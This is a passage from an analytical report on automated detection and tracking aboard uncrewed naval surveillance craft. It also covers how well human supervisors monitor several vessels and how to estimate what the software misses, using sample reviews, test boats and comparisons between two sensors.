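To get this saving, the vessel has to do the detecting and tracking itself. Detection means searching every frame, including the thousands with nothing in them, and someone ashore could do that only if the vessel sent every frame. Tracking needs the detections within seconds, so it makes sense to do it on the vessel too.

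Identification needs far less data, because a person can often work from one good picture. At the Danish trial's rate of about 225 vessels a day for each craft, sending one 100-kilobyte picture of every vessel would add about 23 megabytes a day. A navy can therefore leave identification to people ashore, provided that the software has noticed the vessel and chosen a useful picture.

Radar on a crewed ship produces a similarly large amount of data. According to Bath, a surveillance radar has about a million opportunities for detection every second, more than the tracking computers of the time could process. On older ships, an operator watched the screen and passed on only a few positions. SYS-1 used special electronics to do the same job. Limited processing capacity therefore explains why contacts have to be picked out close to the sensor, but it explains why a machine has to do it only when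 nobody is aboard.

The link is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, because newer satellite services in low orbit can carry a 4-megabit stream from a moving boat. Cost, electrical power and the risk of jamming are still reasons to send short reports, but a navy that badly wanted live video from one vessel could often get it.

### Too few people

Watching one screen of video around the clock takes just over four people, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. The 20 Saildrones that the US Navy had in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific would need 84 people, assuming one screen per craft and no leave. People on such a watch also tire and miss things.

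The US Air Force once automated detection before tracking because it was short of people. In the 1950s it built the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across Arctic Alaska and Canada, to warn of Soviet bombers. Naka and Ward recall in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (2000) that an ordinary radar station needed several hundred staff, including 10 to 15 operators at the screens. The planners wanted a total of ten people at each Arctic station. They also knew that operators are bad at noticing very rare events.

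Naka's team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory turned the radar signal into sound, so that the crew could listen for bombers while doing other work. As a backup, the team fed the same signal to a meter. When its needle touched a second needle set at the threshold, it closed a circuit and rang a bell. The team accepted that the meter might perform worse than a human listener, but it would not be busy with something else.

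The bell worked with 1950s electronics because the task was unusually simple. The stations only had to report that a bomber was coming, not direct fighters to it. Bombers also flew fast, and a moving object shifts the frequency of a radar echo in proportion to its speed. At that radar's frequency, an aircraft approaching at 300 knots would shift the echo by about 1,300 hertz, and a boat at 5 knots by about 20. A filter could remove the echoes of stationary objects and leave the bomber's. A boat moves little faster than the waves around it, and Thurber thought a radar stable enough to measure such small shifts would cost too much for most surface surveillance.

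The Navy also wanted to reduce staffing, but the detector on the Oriskany still didn't work. The wish to use fewer people explains much of the demand for automation, but how long that demand goes unmet depends on how difficult the task is to automate.

An uncrewed fleet can still need many people. In an account on MarineLink, the American supplier Saronic describes an exercise with eight of its Corsair boats more than 70 nautical miles offshore. It says its operators worked continuously, ashore and on support craft.

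### Steps with a quick check, and data to learn from

Each new scan shows whether a tracking program's last prediction was right, and engineers can also test the program without going to sea. In one of IMCO's test cases, a target is eight nautical miles dead ahead and closing at 20 knots. After three minutes of steady tracking, the equipment has to give the closing speed to within 0.8 knots, 95% of the time. Because the manufacturer knows the right answer beforehand, it can find an error and fix it the same day.

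For detection, the 1979 standard required only that an automatic detector perform no worse than a person using the radar display, and gave no figure. The 2004 standard set figures for clear conditions. With a false alarm probability of one in 10,000, an X-band radar must show a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4 nautical miles on at least eight scans out of ten. For rain and rough seas, IMO told manufacturers to state in the manual how much performance would fall and to test this against a benchmark target, but it set no minimum range because clutter varies too much for one simple test.

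The lack of a check may also have delayed automatic detection by hiding how many targets people missed. Emch and Kirkland write that most officers in charge of combat information centers believed their operators were tracking every aircraft of interest. An APL team aboard the USS Mahan in the Gulf of Tonkin recorded the raw radar signal and the tracks that operators had entered in NTDS. Analysts later played the recordings slowly and reconstructed the aircraft's paths, which matched the operators' tracks very poorly. An early version of APL's software, run on the same recordings, found most of the aircraft and kept tracking them. APL had an interest in that result, but the method was sound because people and software worked from the same signal and the analysts could go back over it.

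Engineers wrote the rules for the warships' tracking systems. None of these systems learned from examples, so plentiful training data can't explain why tracking was the first step automated on warships. Data matters much more for cameras. People can label the ships in a photograph by eye, as they did for WUTDet. A faint radar echo is much harder to label, which is why the researchers in the Norwegian fjord trial fitted two boats with satellite positioning.

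Identification has few examples to train on and few ways to check the results. A navy may have only a couple of pictures of the boat it is looking for, and it may never find out what the crew intended.

### Costly errors, and somebody to answer for them

The danger of missing a target was sometimes a reason to add a machine rather than leave detection to people, who were missing too much. The Air Force put an alarm bell on its early-warning line because a miss could have been catastrophic, and planners wanted at least a 99.9% chance of detecting a bomber before it crossed the line. Similarly, the Navy had to find every boat on Thurber's missile ranges before it fired.

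High stakes have a different effect when the machine's output leads directly to an irreversible act, such as a strike. The designers of NTDS left such acts to people. According to ETHW, the computer ranked threats and recommended a weapon, but a person had to pull the firing key, because the designers wanted to help human judgment rather than replace it.

The effect of responsibility on automation is hard to separate from the effect of how much harm errors do, because the steps where errors do the most harm are usually also those where a commander has to answer for the decision. The distinction is slightly clearer in merchant shipping. IMCO let machines do the plotting but asked governments to train masters and deck officers in the equipment's limitations and possible errors. An officer could leave the calculation to the machine and still decide whether to turn the ship. This suggests that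 responsibility slows the automation of decisions more than the automation of the steps that inform them, though some of those steps strongly influence the decision.

### Why cameras reversed the order

On uncrewed boats with cameras, detection was automated before tracking, or at least no later than it. Toh's 2017 program detected a ship in each frame, then used changes in the box around it to infer whether the ship was turning or approaching. The multi-boat video trackers published in 2025 and 2026 also start with boxes from a detector.

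Some camera systems track a target automatically only after a person has picked it out. The US Navy's Walleye glide bomb, which entered service in 1967, could stay locked on a target that a pilot had selected on a television screen. Some boat trackers still start from a box that a person draws. The reversal is therefore more a feature of uncrewed surveillance than of cameras in general.

The main difference from the old warships is that nobody is aboard an unmanned vessel to pick out contacts. If its data link is too narrow for people elsewhere to do this, the tracking software has nothing to track unless other software does the detecting. Images can also arrive too fast to mark by hand. A warship's air-search radar typically gave a new picture every eight to ten seconds, which left an operator time to mark a few echoes, but video may have 25 frames a second. Finally, neural networks and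 large sets of labeled pictures became available together in the 2010s and gave engineers a detector that earlier radar engineers had lacked.

The consequences of an error and the need for someone to be accountable for it explain little of this difference, because they applied to both. They do help explain why people still do the identification, whichever order was followed.

### The four-stage model

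In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

The scale for automating decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own, ignoring people. The Naval Tactical Data System was at about level 4 when it recommended a weapon. The Abu Dhabi search drone was at level 5 because it waited for an operator to confirm the target before moving in.

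In surveillance, detection is mostly a matter of acquiring information, while tracking and classification are mostly a matter of analysing it. Identification is also analysis, but it often determines the decision that follows. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how automation would affect the people using it, and then how reliable it was and how serious its errors would be. Following that advice, a navy could automate the early stages heavily and be more cautious about automating decisions, which is roughly what navies have done.

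The model guides design but doesn't predict which stage engineers will manage to automate first. Warship computers analysed movement well before they could reliably acquire echoes. The model's stages don't capture the technical difference between these two tasks.

The main criticism of such scales is that they treat work as a fixed quantity that a designer can move from person to machine piece by piece. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the work. When software takes over detection, the watchstander has to judge whether the software is working, investigate its false alarms and consider what it may have missed. None of these tasks existed when the same person was looking at the raw radar picture, and a level number doesn't show them. A single number also leaves out the effect of conditions. Software at level 7 may be safe on a calm day but create much extra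 work in a rough sea.

### The MARTAC claims

Two announcements in 2026, both from suppliers, suggest that the human role is shrinking fast. In May, the Florida boatbuilder MARTAC (2026) announced that its T38 Devil Ray had completed an eight-day autonomous mission off California. In October, the camera company SEA.AI announced that MARTAC had chosen its system for its uncrewed boats. According to MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* (2026), the system classifies contacts "without requiring human review of imagery".

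The basic facts of the voyage are fairly credible. The Navy's Point Mugu Sea Range, the successor to Thurber's California test range, owns the boat and operated it on the voyage. The Navy could easily contradict a false claim that the boat spent 192 hours at sea or went 400 nautical miles from shore. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) adds that the boat had no escort, held its position for long periods and returned autonomously.

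But much of the press coverage isn't independent. Navy Leaders' *MARTAC Hails Success Of Eight-Day Devil Ray USV Mission* (2026) attributes the claim that nobody intervened to a company statement. The Defense Post's *MARTAC Devil Ray USV Completes Eight-Day Autonomous Mission Off California* likewise cites the company for the claim that the boat followed the collision rules when avoiding other vessels.

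Even if all of this is accurate, the voyage is mainly evidence of endurance and steering. Hundreds of miles offshore, a boat may meet few others, and it could fail to detect several of them without hitting any. To judge the boat as a surveillance craft, a navy would need to know how many vessels came within range and how many of those the software reported.

The October announcement leaves out more. It cites the May voyage as an example of why a boat needs onboard vision, but it doesn't say that SEA.AI's system was aboard at the time. It gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or accuracy by type of vessel. It also argues that a boat so far out cannot rely on a remote operator to review images. That is a good reason to detect contacts on board, but it doesn't justify showing people no pictures at all, since sending a single still takes very little bandwidth. SEA.AI had left the skipper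 to interpret each alert from its yacht camera.

The claim is also limited to the system reporting the type of vessel or object, its heading and how close it is. This covers detection, classification and some tracking, but not which vessel it is or what its crew intends. If the claim is true, classification has moved onto the boat but identification has not.

The nearest government-led evidence concerns a rival. In August, Naval Today's *HII's Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026) reported on tests of the Watcher, a small interceptor made by HII and MetalCraft Marine. It is unrelated to the boat of the same name that the Coast Guard tested in 2020. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, credited it with monitoring an area for surface threats and sprinting to intercept an uncooperative vessel. The tests included government-led assessments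 of its autonomy, which makes them better evidence than a supplier's claims alone. But the report contains no detection figures either, and the Watcher runs HII's own software, so its results don't show how well SEA.AI's software performs.

A navy could answer much of the question with the method APL used in the Gulf of Tonkin. It could store all the video from a patrol, have people search a sample of it afterwards, and compare what they found with what the software reported at the time.

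## The human as supervisor of several vessels

Once software detects and tracks contacts, the watchstander mainly supervises, deciding where each craft searches, reading the software's alerts, confirming identifications and stepping in when something breaks. Navies want one person to do this for many vessels at once. Psychologists have studied why that is difficult since the Second World War, when trained British radar operators repeatedly missed submarines.

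### The job and who does it

Between alerts a supervisor may have little to do, but that can change within minutes if a radar stops working, a satellite link drops or somebody tries to steal the craft. Nextgov reported that Iranian forces twice tried to capture Saildrones in 2022 before the US Navy caught them.

Commercial operators face the same change. In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, Gilissen (2026) describes a move from one operator per vessel to one operator who oversees several and intervenes mainly when needed. He argues that this person must be able to take control of any vessel at any time, and that every vessel needs a way to reach a safe state when its sensors or communications fail.

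Software also takes over some of the clerical work. The US Coast Guard tells watchstanders that its Coastal Sentinel system will put all their sensor data in one place, translate radio calls and take notes automatically. It says this will reduce their mental load but publishes no measurements.

Contractors and sailors usually share the supervision. In the Baltic trial of June 2025, Saildrone owned and operated the craft and supplied the data as a service, according to Schuler. Task Force 59 mostly used the same arrangement, partly because it requires far less training for sailors. The company's pilots look after the craft, and naval watchstanders decide which contacts matter.

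Under that division, the people who best understand how the equipment fails work for the company, while the people who act on its reports work for the navy. If a pilot notices that salt has covered a camera and doesn't tell the watch floor, watchstanders may see an empty display and wrongly conclude that no vessels are nearby.

Staffing figures are scarce. Task Force 59's commander said in 2023 that each sailor controlled "multiples" of drones, but gave no number, and Schuler's account of the Baltic trial omits the number of people on duty. Aviation has firmer figures. *GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules allow a pilot to control only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Military drones have normally needed at least one operator each, although a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed one commander supervising several cooperating aircraft.

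### How long people can watch a screen

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching for small blips on a radar screen. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

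Mackworth built a dull task that resembled the radar watch. A pointer moved around a blank white dial one step a second, and volunteers had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes and describes sessions of one or two hours, as well as a version with two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

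*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments showed the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals that volunteers detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

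Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report anything doubtful, much as a radar detects fewer boats when an engineer raises its threshold. They may also look away or think about something else. According to the review, these lapses are hard to distinguish from the other two causes, because a person who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones.

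Staying alert is in some ways harder on a watch floor than in Mackworth's laboratory. His volunteers had a signal to report every couple of minutes, but a surveillance watch may go hours without an important contact, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. They also do worse when the display shows more irrelevant events, and combining the tracks of ten vessels on one screen adds many of these.

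Experiments with several displays gave mixed results. When volunteers monitored three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources, performance barely declined over several hours, but the volunteers missed many signals throughout. Steady performance over a long watch is therefore not enough to show that a supervisor is detecting signals reliably.

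### What the watch on the USS Fitzgerald missed

A navy should compare uncrewed surveillance with how well crews actually perform, and crews also miss vessels. On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, killing seven sailors. Visibility was about ten miles and the sea was fairly calm.

Six people were on watch on the bridge. Seven more in the combat information center were responsible for monitoring nearby ships, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board. Many of them told investigators that no ship had come close enough to plot, but images saved by the ship's navigation system showed many ships within the captain's limits for tracking and reporting. The sailor operating a night-vision camera said he had seen at least 80 vessels during the watch.

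The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* include a timeline of the Fitzgerald's collision with the ACX Crystal. Six entries between 11:50 p.m. and 1:08 a.m. record nearby ships whose course or speed the watch did not work out. At 1:08 the Fitzgerald crossed about 650 yards in front of one of them. It had lookouts only on its left side, and the ACX Crystal was approaching from the right.

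Much of the missing information was available in the room. One surface radar was showing a lot of clutter, but neither of the two people responsible for the surface plot switched to the other radar, which was sending contacts to the navigation display. They could also have looked at that display directly. AIS was receiving other ships' positions too, but the US Navy found that the supervisors who should have been using it were not.

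Fatigue contributed to the collision, which happened at 1:30 a.m., three and a half hours into the watch. The officer in charge of the bridge had been up since 4 a.m. the previous day, apart from an hour's nap. The camera operator kept falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand.

The missed contacts were only part of the cause. The officer in charge of the bridge saw two ships on radar at about 12 miles, and the NTSB mainly blamed the bridge team's failure to turn or slow down in time. Investigators differ on which ship she was tracking. The NTSB thought she had probably tracked the ACX Crystal, while the Navy considered this uncertain. Japan's transport safety board concluded that the destroyer's crew had probably been paying attention to another container ship on a parallel course.

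One accident can't show how often crews miss vessels, and investigators look closely only at watches that go wrong. But the APL recordings from the Gulf of Tonkin also showed operators missing much of what was on their radar. Software that marks every contact would probably have given a course and speed for most of the ships around the Fitzgerald. It might not have prevented the collision, because the navigation display already showed ships that the people in the combat information center didn't look at.

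### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention.

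The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid noticed 59% of those events, while students who had only the gauges noticed 97%. The aid also gave some wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed them about 65% of the time.

On a watch floor, the first mistake would be to assume that no alert means no suspicious vessel. The second would be to approve a wrong identification despite having the picture on the screen. The students could have caught every error by reading the gauges, but a supervisor ashore often can't, because software on the vessel has already chosen which data to send.

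Complacency is a related problem, in which people check a machine less because it has been working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it in 1993. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

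In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the software's failures. Complacency therefore did the most harm when people had other work. A person supervising several vessels always has other work. A navy will also want software that is highly and consistently reliable, which is the kind people check least.

These were laboratory studies, mostly of flying tasks, and trained watchstanders may do better, though there is little direct evidence either way. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) reports that research on how people work with USVs is scarce compared with research on drones and self-driving cars.

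### How many vessels one person can manage

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The estimate is:

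fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vessel can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 18/3 + 1 = 7. While the first vessel works alone, the supervisor has time to help six others for 3 minutes each.

That schedule leaves the supervisor no spare time, because seven vessels need 7 × 3 = 21 minutes of attention in every 21-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each vessel takes up a seventh of the supervisor's time, so four vessels keep the supervisor under that limit (57%) and five slightly exceed it (71%).

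The formula also assumes that each vessel gets help the moment it needs it. In practice a vessel may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With three minutes of waiting, the example becomes 18/(3 + 3) + 1 = 4.

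Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulation where each operator supervised four armed drones. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only had to handle exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. The simulation didn't test more than four drones per operator, so any larger number comes from the formula, not from observation.

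An average waiting time also doesn't show how often several vessels need help at once. If seven vessels each need help a seventh of the time, independently of one another, there is about a 26% chance at any moment that at least two need it. With four vessels, the chance is about 10%. Real problems often aren't independent, because a storm can cover every camera in the area with spray and one satellite fault can cut off the whole fleet.

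The estimate can also be too optimistic for other reasons. As the number of robots grows, the supervisor has more to remember about each one, so every interaction takes longer. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. A five-knot Voyager may be easy to leave alone for that reason, but its slowness doesn't reduce the number of passing vessels that need checking. A craft whose software has stopped detecting small boats may still steer normally, so its supervisor can leave it alone for hours without realising it needs help.

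The best evidence that one person can manage many more comes from drone deliveries. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots from the delivery company Wing in a simulator. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions, one with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and the other with a target of 80 to 100. In both sessions, crewed aircraft came near and the weather turned bad. Adams and colleagues estimated workload from sensor measurements such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range.

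The results don't justify Adams and colleagues' conclusion that they "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. With six pilots, a study could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. Every pilot also did the session with more drones second, after an hour's practice. An hour is also much shorter than a naval watch.

The study suggests that the number of craft matters less than the number of decisions they create. Wing's drones handle most events themselves, and the pilots spent most of their time looking at a display of nearby crewed aircraft, whose number didn't grow as drones were added. Each added surveillance vessel, however, brings in more contacts, some of which will need a decision. *GURU* also cites earlier field studies by Adams and others in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but with a workload that repeatedly crossed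 the threshold for overload.

### Why most alerts can be false

An alert system is supposed to let supervisors ignore most contacts. Take a watch floor that receives 1,000 contacts a day, of which five matter. Its software catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest:

true alerts = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alerts = 0.02 × 995 ≈ 20

The supervisor gets about 24 alerts a day, and fewer than one in five is real. The software makes few mistakes per contact, but most alerts are false because there are 199 unimportant contacts for every important one. Computer security analysts also look through large numbers of alerts, most of them false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

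The next table compares this setting with a stricter one and with better software.

| Software | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Important contacts missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 4.5 | 20 | 18% | 0.5 |
| Same software, stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 3.5 | 5 | 41% | 1.5 |
| Better software: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4.5 | 1 | 82% | 0.5 |

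With the original setting, a supervisor who dismisses every alert is right more than 80% of the time. After several quiet days of false alerts, most people would learn to do roughly that. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If supervisors did the same and couldn't tell real alerts from false ones, they would act on fewer than one of the 4.5 real alerts each day.

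Approving everything can be just as tempting when approval only sends a fast drone to take a closer look. The quickest way to clear a list of 24 alerts is to approve them all, and that may even be sensible until the drones run short of fuel. The habit becomes dangerous if the same supervisor later uses the same button to approve boardings.

More reliable software makes operators more likely to approve its results without checking them, because doing so is nearly always right. When the Abu Dhabi matching program reported the target boat, it was right more than 99% of the time. An operator who approved every match without checking would almost never be wrong, but would probably miss the rare false match.

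Checking contacts that produced no alert turns up important ones even less often. In the original example, about 976 contacts a day go unflagged, including one important contact every two days. A supervisor picking unflagged contacts at random would have to check almost 2,000, on average, to find an important one.

### The load in the Baltic

The four Voyagers in NATO's trial tracked hundreds of vessels a day, which gives some idea of how many contacts a small fleet produces. They patrolled the Gulf of Finland and the western Baltic from June 16 to 27, 2025, through gale-force winds and waves of more than two metres. According to Schuler, they also picked out the ships playing the enemy in an exercise, as well as Russian military vessels and tankers from the "shadow fleet" that Russia uses to evade sanctions.

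The account is favourable to Saildrone and gives no exact count. If "hundreds" means 400 a day, a new vessel appeared every 3.6 minutes, and a single watchstander who stayed under the 70% limit could spend about two and a half minutes on each. Saildrone later reported 900 a day from Danish waters, which would reduce this to just over a minute. That's enough to glance at a picture and check an AIS name, but not to look into where a vessel has been. The watchstander would have even less time if they also had to redirect craft or deal with faults.

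Alerts would make four craft manageable. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of 400 vessels a day, the watch floor would get eight false alerts. Task Force 59's goal of 100 drones per sailor would be much harder to manage. At the Danish rate of about 225 vessels a day for each craft, 100 craft would report 22,500 vessels a day and produce about 450 false alerts. If each took three minutes to dismiss, false alerts alone would take one person more than 22 hours a day. Craft in emptier water would report fewer vessels, and merging reports of the same ship would help, but the software would also need a much lower false alert rate.

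### Limits, breaks and judging first

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of alerts. Evidence that this helps comes mainly from other fields. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied alerts in doctors' computer systems and found that the chance of a doctor accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Doctors also paid less attention to reminders they had seen before. Similarly, a ferry may set off the same alert on a watch floor every evening, and software could safely stop repeating it as long as the ferry behaves as usual.

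Reducing other alerts usually means raising a threshold, which in the second row of the table triples the number of important contacts missed. A navy that sets a limit should therefore decide how many extra misses it will accept, as well as how many alerts its staff can handle.

Regular breaks are the best-supported way to maintain vigilance. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped. Warning them to be especially careful at certain times did not help, though one volunteer group improved sharply after a telephone call urging them to try harder.

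Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off would raise the number of people needed to keep one screen staffed around the clock from four to eight, unless they did other useful work in between. More changes of watch also mean more chances to lose information. The officer in charge of the Fitzgerald's combat information center said that her team hadn't discussed the heavy traffic they were likely to meet, and didn't normally do so. If a navy rotates people often, it needs a short written handover listing open alerts and faulty sensors.

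After the Fitzgerald collision and another that August, the US Navy required its ships to keep watches at the same hours each day. Until then, a team's watch could move from the small hours one day to late evening and then to early evening the next. Fixed hours should help people sleep, although the NTSB's report doesn't measure the effect on missed contacts. Watch floors ashore can adopt fixed hours more easily than ships can.

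Forced independent judgement requires the supervisor to decide what a contact is before seeing the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accepted a computer's advice. Their 199 volunteers were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but the volunteers liked them least. Supervisors under pressure might look for ways around such a rule.

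The method also takes time, so it suits a few serious decisions better than every alert. Before a boarding, for example, the display could show the picture and the track without the software's label, and the watchstander would choose a type or a name. If that choice differed from the software's label, a second person would look. The method can't help with a vessel that the software never reported.

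Adding a second person at the same screen may help little. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid did not flag, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many unflagged events. The USS Fitzgerald had seven people monitoring the ships around it and still collided with one in 2017. Second watchstanders are more likely to help if they work from different evidence, such as radar when the first has only the camera.

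## Checking what the machine did not report

In 2025, Saildrone's William Byrne told SIGNAL Media that the operator ashore is "only seeing what is relevant", because software aboard each craft has already chosen the data.

This filtering lets a small team handle many craft, but the team can correct only the software's false alarms, such as a wave reported as a boat. If the software misclassifies a boat as a wave, it doesn't report the boat, so the watchstander never sees it.

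Approving alerts therefore measures precision but not recall. Suppose a watch floor receives 100 reports in a day and confirms that 95 of them are boats. The software found 95% of the boats if 100 passed the craft that day, but only 25% if 380 did. The watch floor's records would be the same in both cases. To estimate how many boats the software misses, a navy needs evidence that the software has not filtered.

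### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct method is for people to search randomly chosen stretches of the stored sensor data, much as APL's analysts reviewed the USS Mahan's radar recordings.

Suppose the reviewers find 300 vessel passages and the software reported every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the software misses a fraction p of passages, independently of one another, the chance of finding no misses in the sample is:

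(1 − p)^300

If the machine misses 1% of passages, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely, so a navy that finds no misses can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no misses, dividing three by the number of passages gives roughly the same limit. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

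The table shows how much recording a navy would need at about 225 vessels a day per craft, the rate in the Danish trial, and at 10 a day in quieter water.

| Passages reviewed, with no misses | Miss rate is probably below | Recording needed at 225 vessels a day | At 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 hours | 3 days |
| 100 | 3% | 11 hours | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 32 hours | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 days | 300 days |

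The limit applies to the average vessel, which may not be the kind a navy cares about. If 15 of the 300 passages were small boats without AIS and the machine found all 15, that shows only that its miss rate for such boats is probably below 18%. A navy looking for smugglers would have to review many more hours from places where small boats are common. It should also spread the sample over many days, because one rough afternoon can cause a run of misses.

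Storing the recordings costs little. A camera that produces 4 megabits a second fills about 4.3 terabytes in a 100-day patrol, and the hypothetical radar with 800,000 cells would add about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per cell. A few hard drives can hold that, even with several cameras. Paying people to review the recordings costs more, especially since they get tired and miss boats. Having two people search the same recording separately would show how often reviewers miss boats, but it would double the work.

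The recordings may also not come ashore until the craft returns for service, months after a miss. In the meantime, the craft could send a small random sample. One 100-kilobyte picture every 15 minutes is about 10 megabytes a day. The Coast Guard's Watcher recorded an image every 10 seconds in its 2020 trial, according to Defense Media Network, so the sample would be one picture in 90. The craft must choose the pictures at fixed times or at random, regardless of what the software found in them.

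Reviewers can find only what the sensors recorded. If a boat is behind a swell, lost in fog or below the horizon, it does not appear in the recording. A miss rate below 1% therefore means the machine missed fewer than 1% of the boats that a person could find in the recording.

### Sending boats with known positions

A navy can test the sensors as well as the software by sending out its own boats with satellite-positioning receivers. Testers then know when each boat came within range and can count the passages the system failed to report.

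The U.S. Coast Guard (2020) announced a month-long trial off Oahu using craft that contractors owned and operated. In the second week of the trial, target vessels imitated illegal fishing by setting long lines at the edge of a restricted zone and switching off AIS as they entered protected areas. Saildrone says its craft detected and tracked them. To calculate a detection rate from such a trial, testers also have to count every pass and record the distance and sea conditions.

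Each passage takes a boat, a crew and fuel, so such tests tend to be small. Twenty passages without a miss put the miss rate below about 14%. The results also apply only to boats like those the navy sends, in weather that is safe for their crews. A small test boat will probably stay in harbour on the roughest days, when small boats are hardest to detect.

The watchstanders and the contractor's pilots should not know when a test boat is coming, or they may watch more carefully than usual. The test location can also affect the results, because software tends to do better in waters like those it trained on. Inside Defense reported that Pentagon evaluators criticised the Navy for testing Knifefish, an underwater drone that hunts mines, in areas similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned its classification software.

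### Comparing two sensors

When two sensors search the same water, each can detect boats the other missed. The overlap between their detections gives an estimate of how many boats both missed, much as biologists estimate fish and bird populations.

Suppose a camera finds 80 vessels, a radar finds 90, and 72 vessels appear on both lists. The camera found 72 of the radar's 90 vessels, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the vessels present, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general:

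estimated total = camera's count × radar's count / number found by both

80 × 90 / 72 = 100

The two sensors found 80 + 90 − 72 = 98 different vessels between them, so an estimated two escaped both.

The formula assumes that a boat the radar misses is no harder for the camera to find than any other boat. At sea this is often false, because a low wooden boat gives both a weak radar echo and a small, faint camera image. If 20 more boats had passed and both sensors had missed all of them, the counts would still be 80, 90 and 72, and the formula would still give an estimate of two missed boats when the true number was 22.

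Separate estimates for large and small boats can help. In the next example, 100 large and 100 small boats pass. Each sensor detects 90% of the large boats and 30% of the small ones.

| | Camera | Radar | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large boats | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Small boats | 30 | 30 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| All boats together | 120 | 120 | 90 | 160 | 200 |

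A single estimate for boats of all sizes misses 40 of them. Separate estimates for each size are right here because each sensor misses boats of a given size at random. They would be too low if the same swell hid a boat from both sensors, which is likely when both are on the same short mast. No version of the formula can count a group of boats that neither sensor ever detects.

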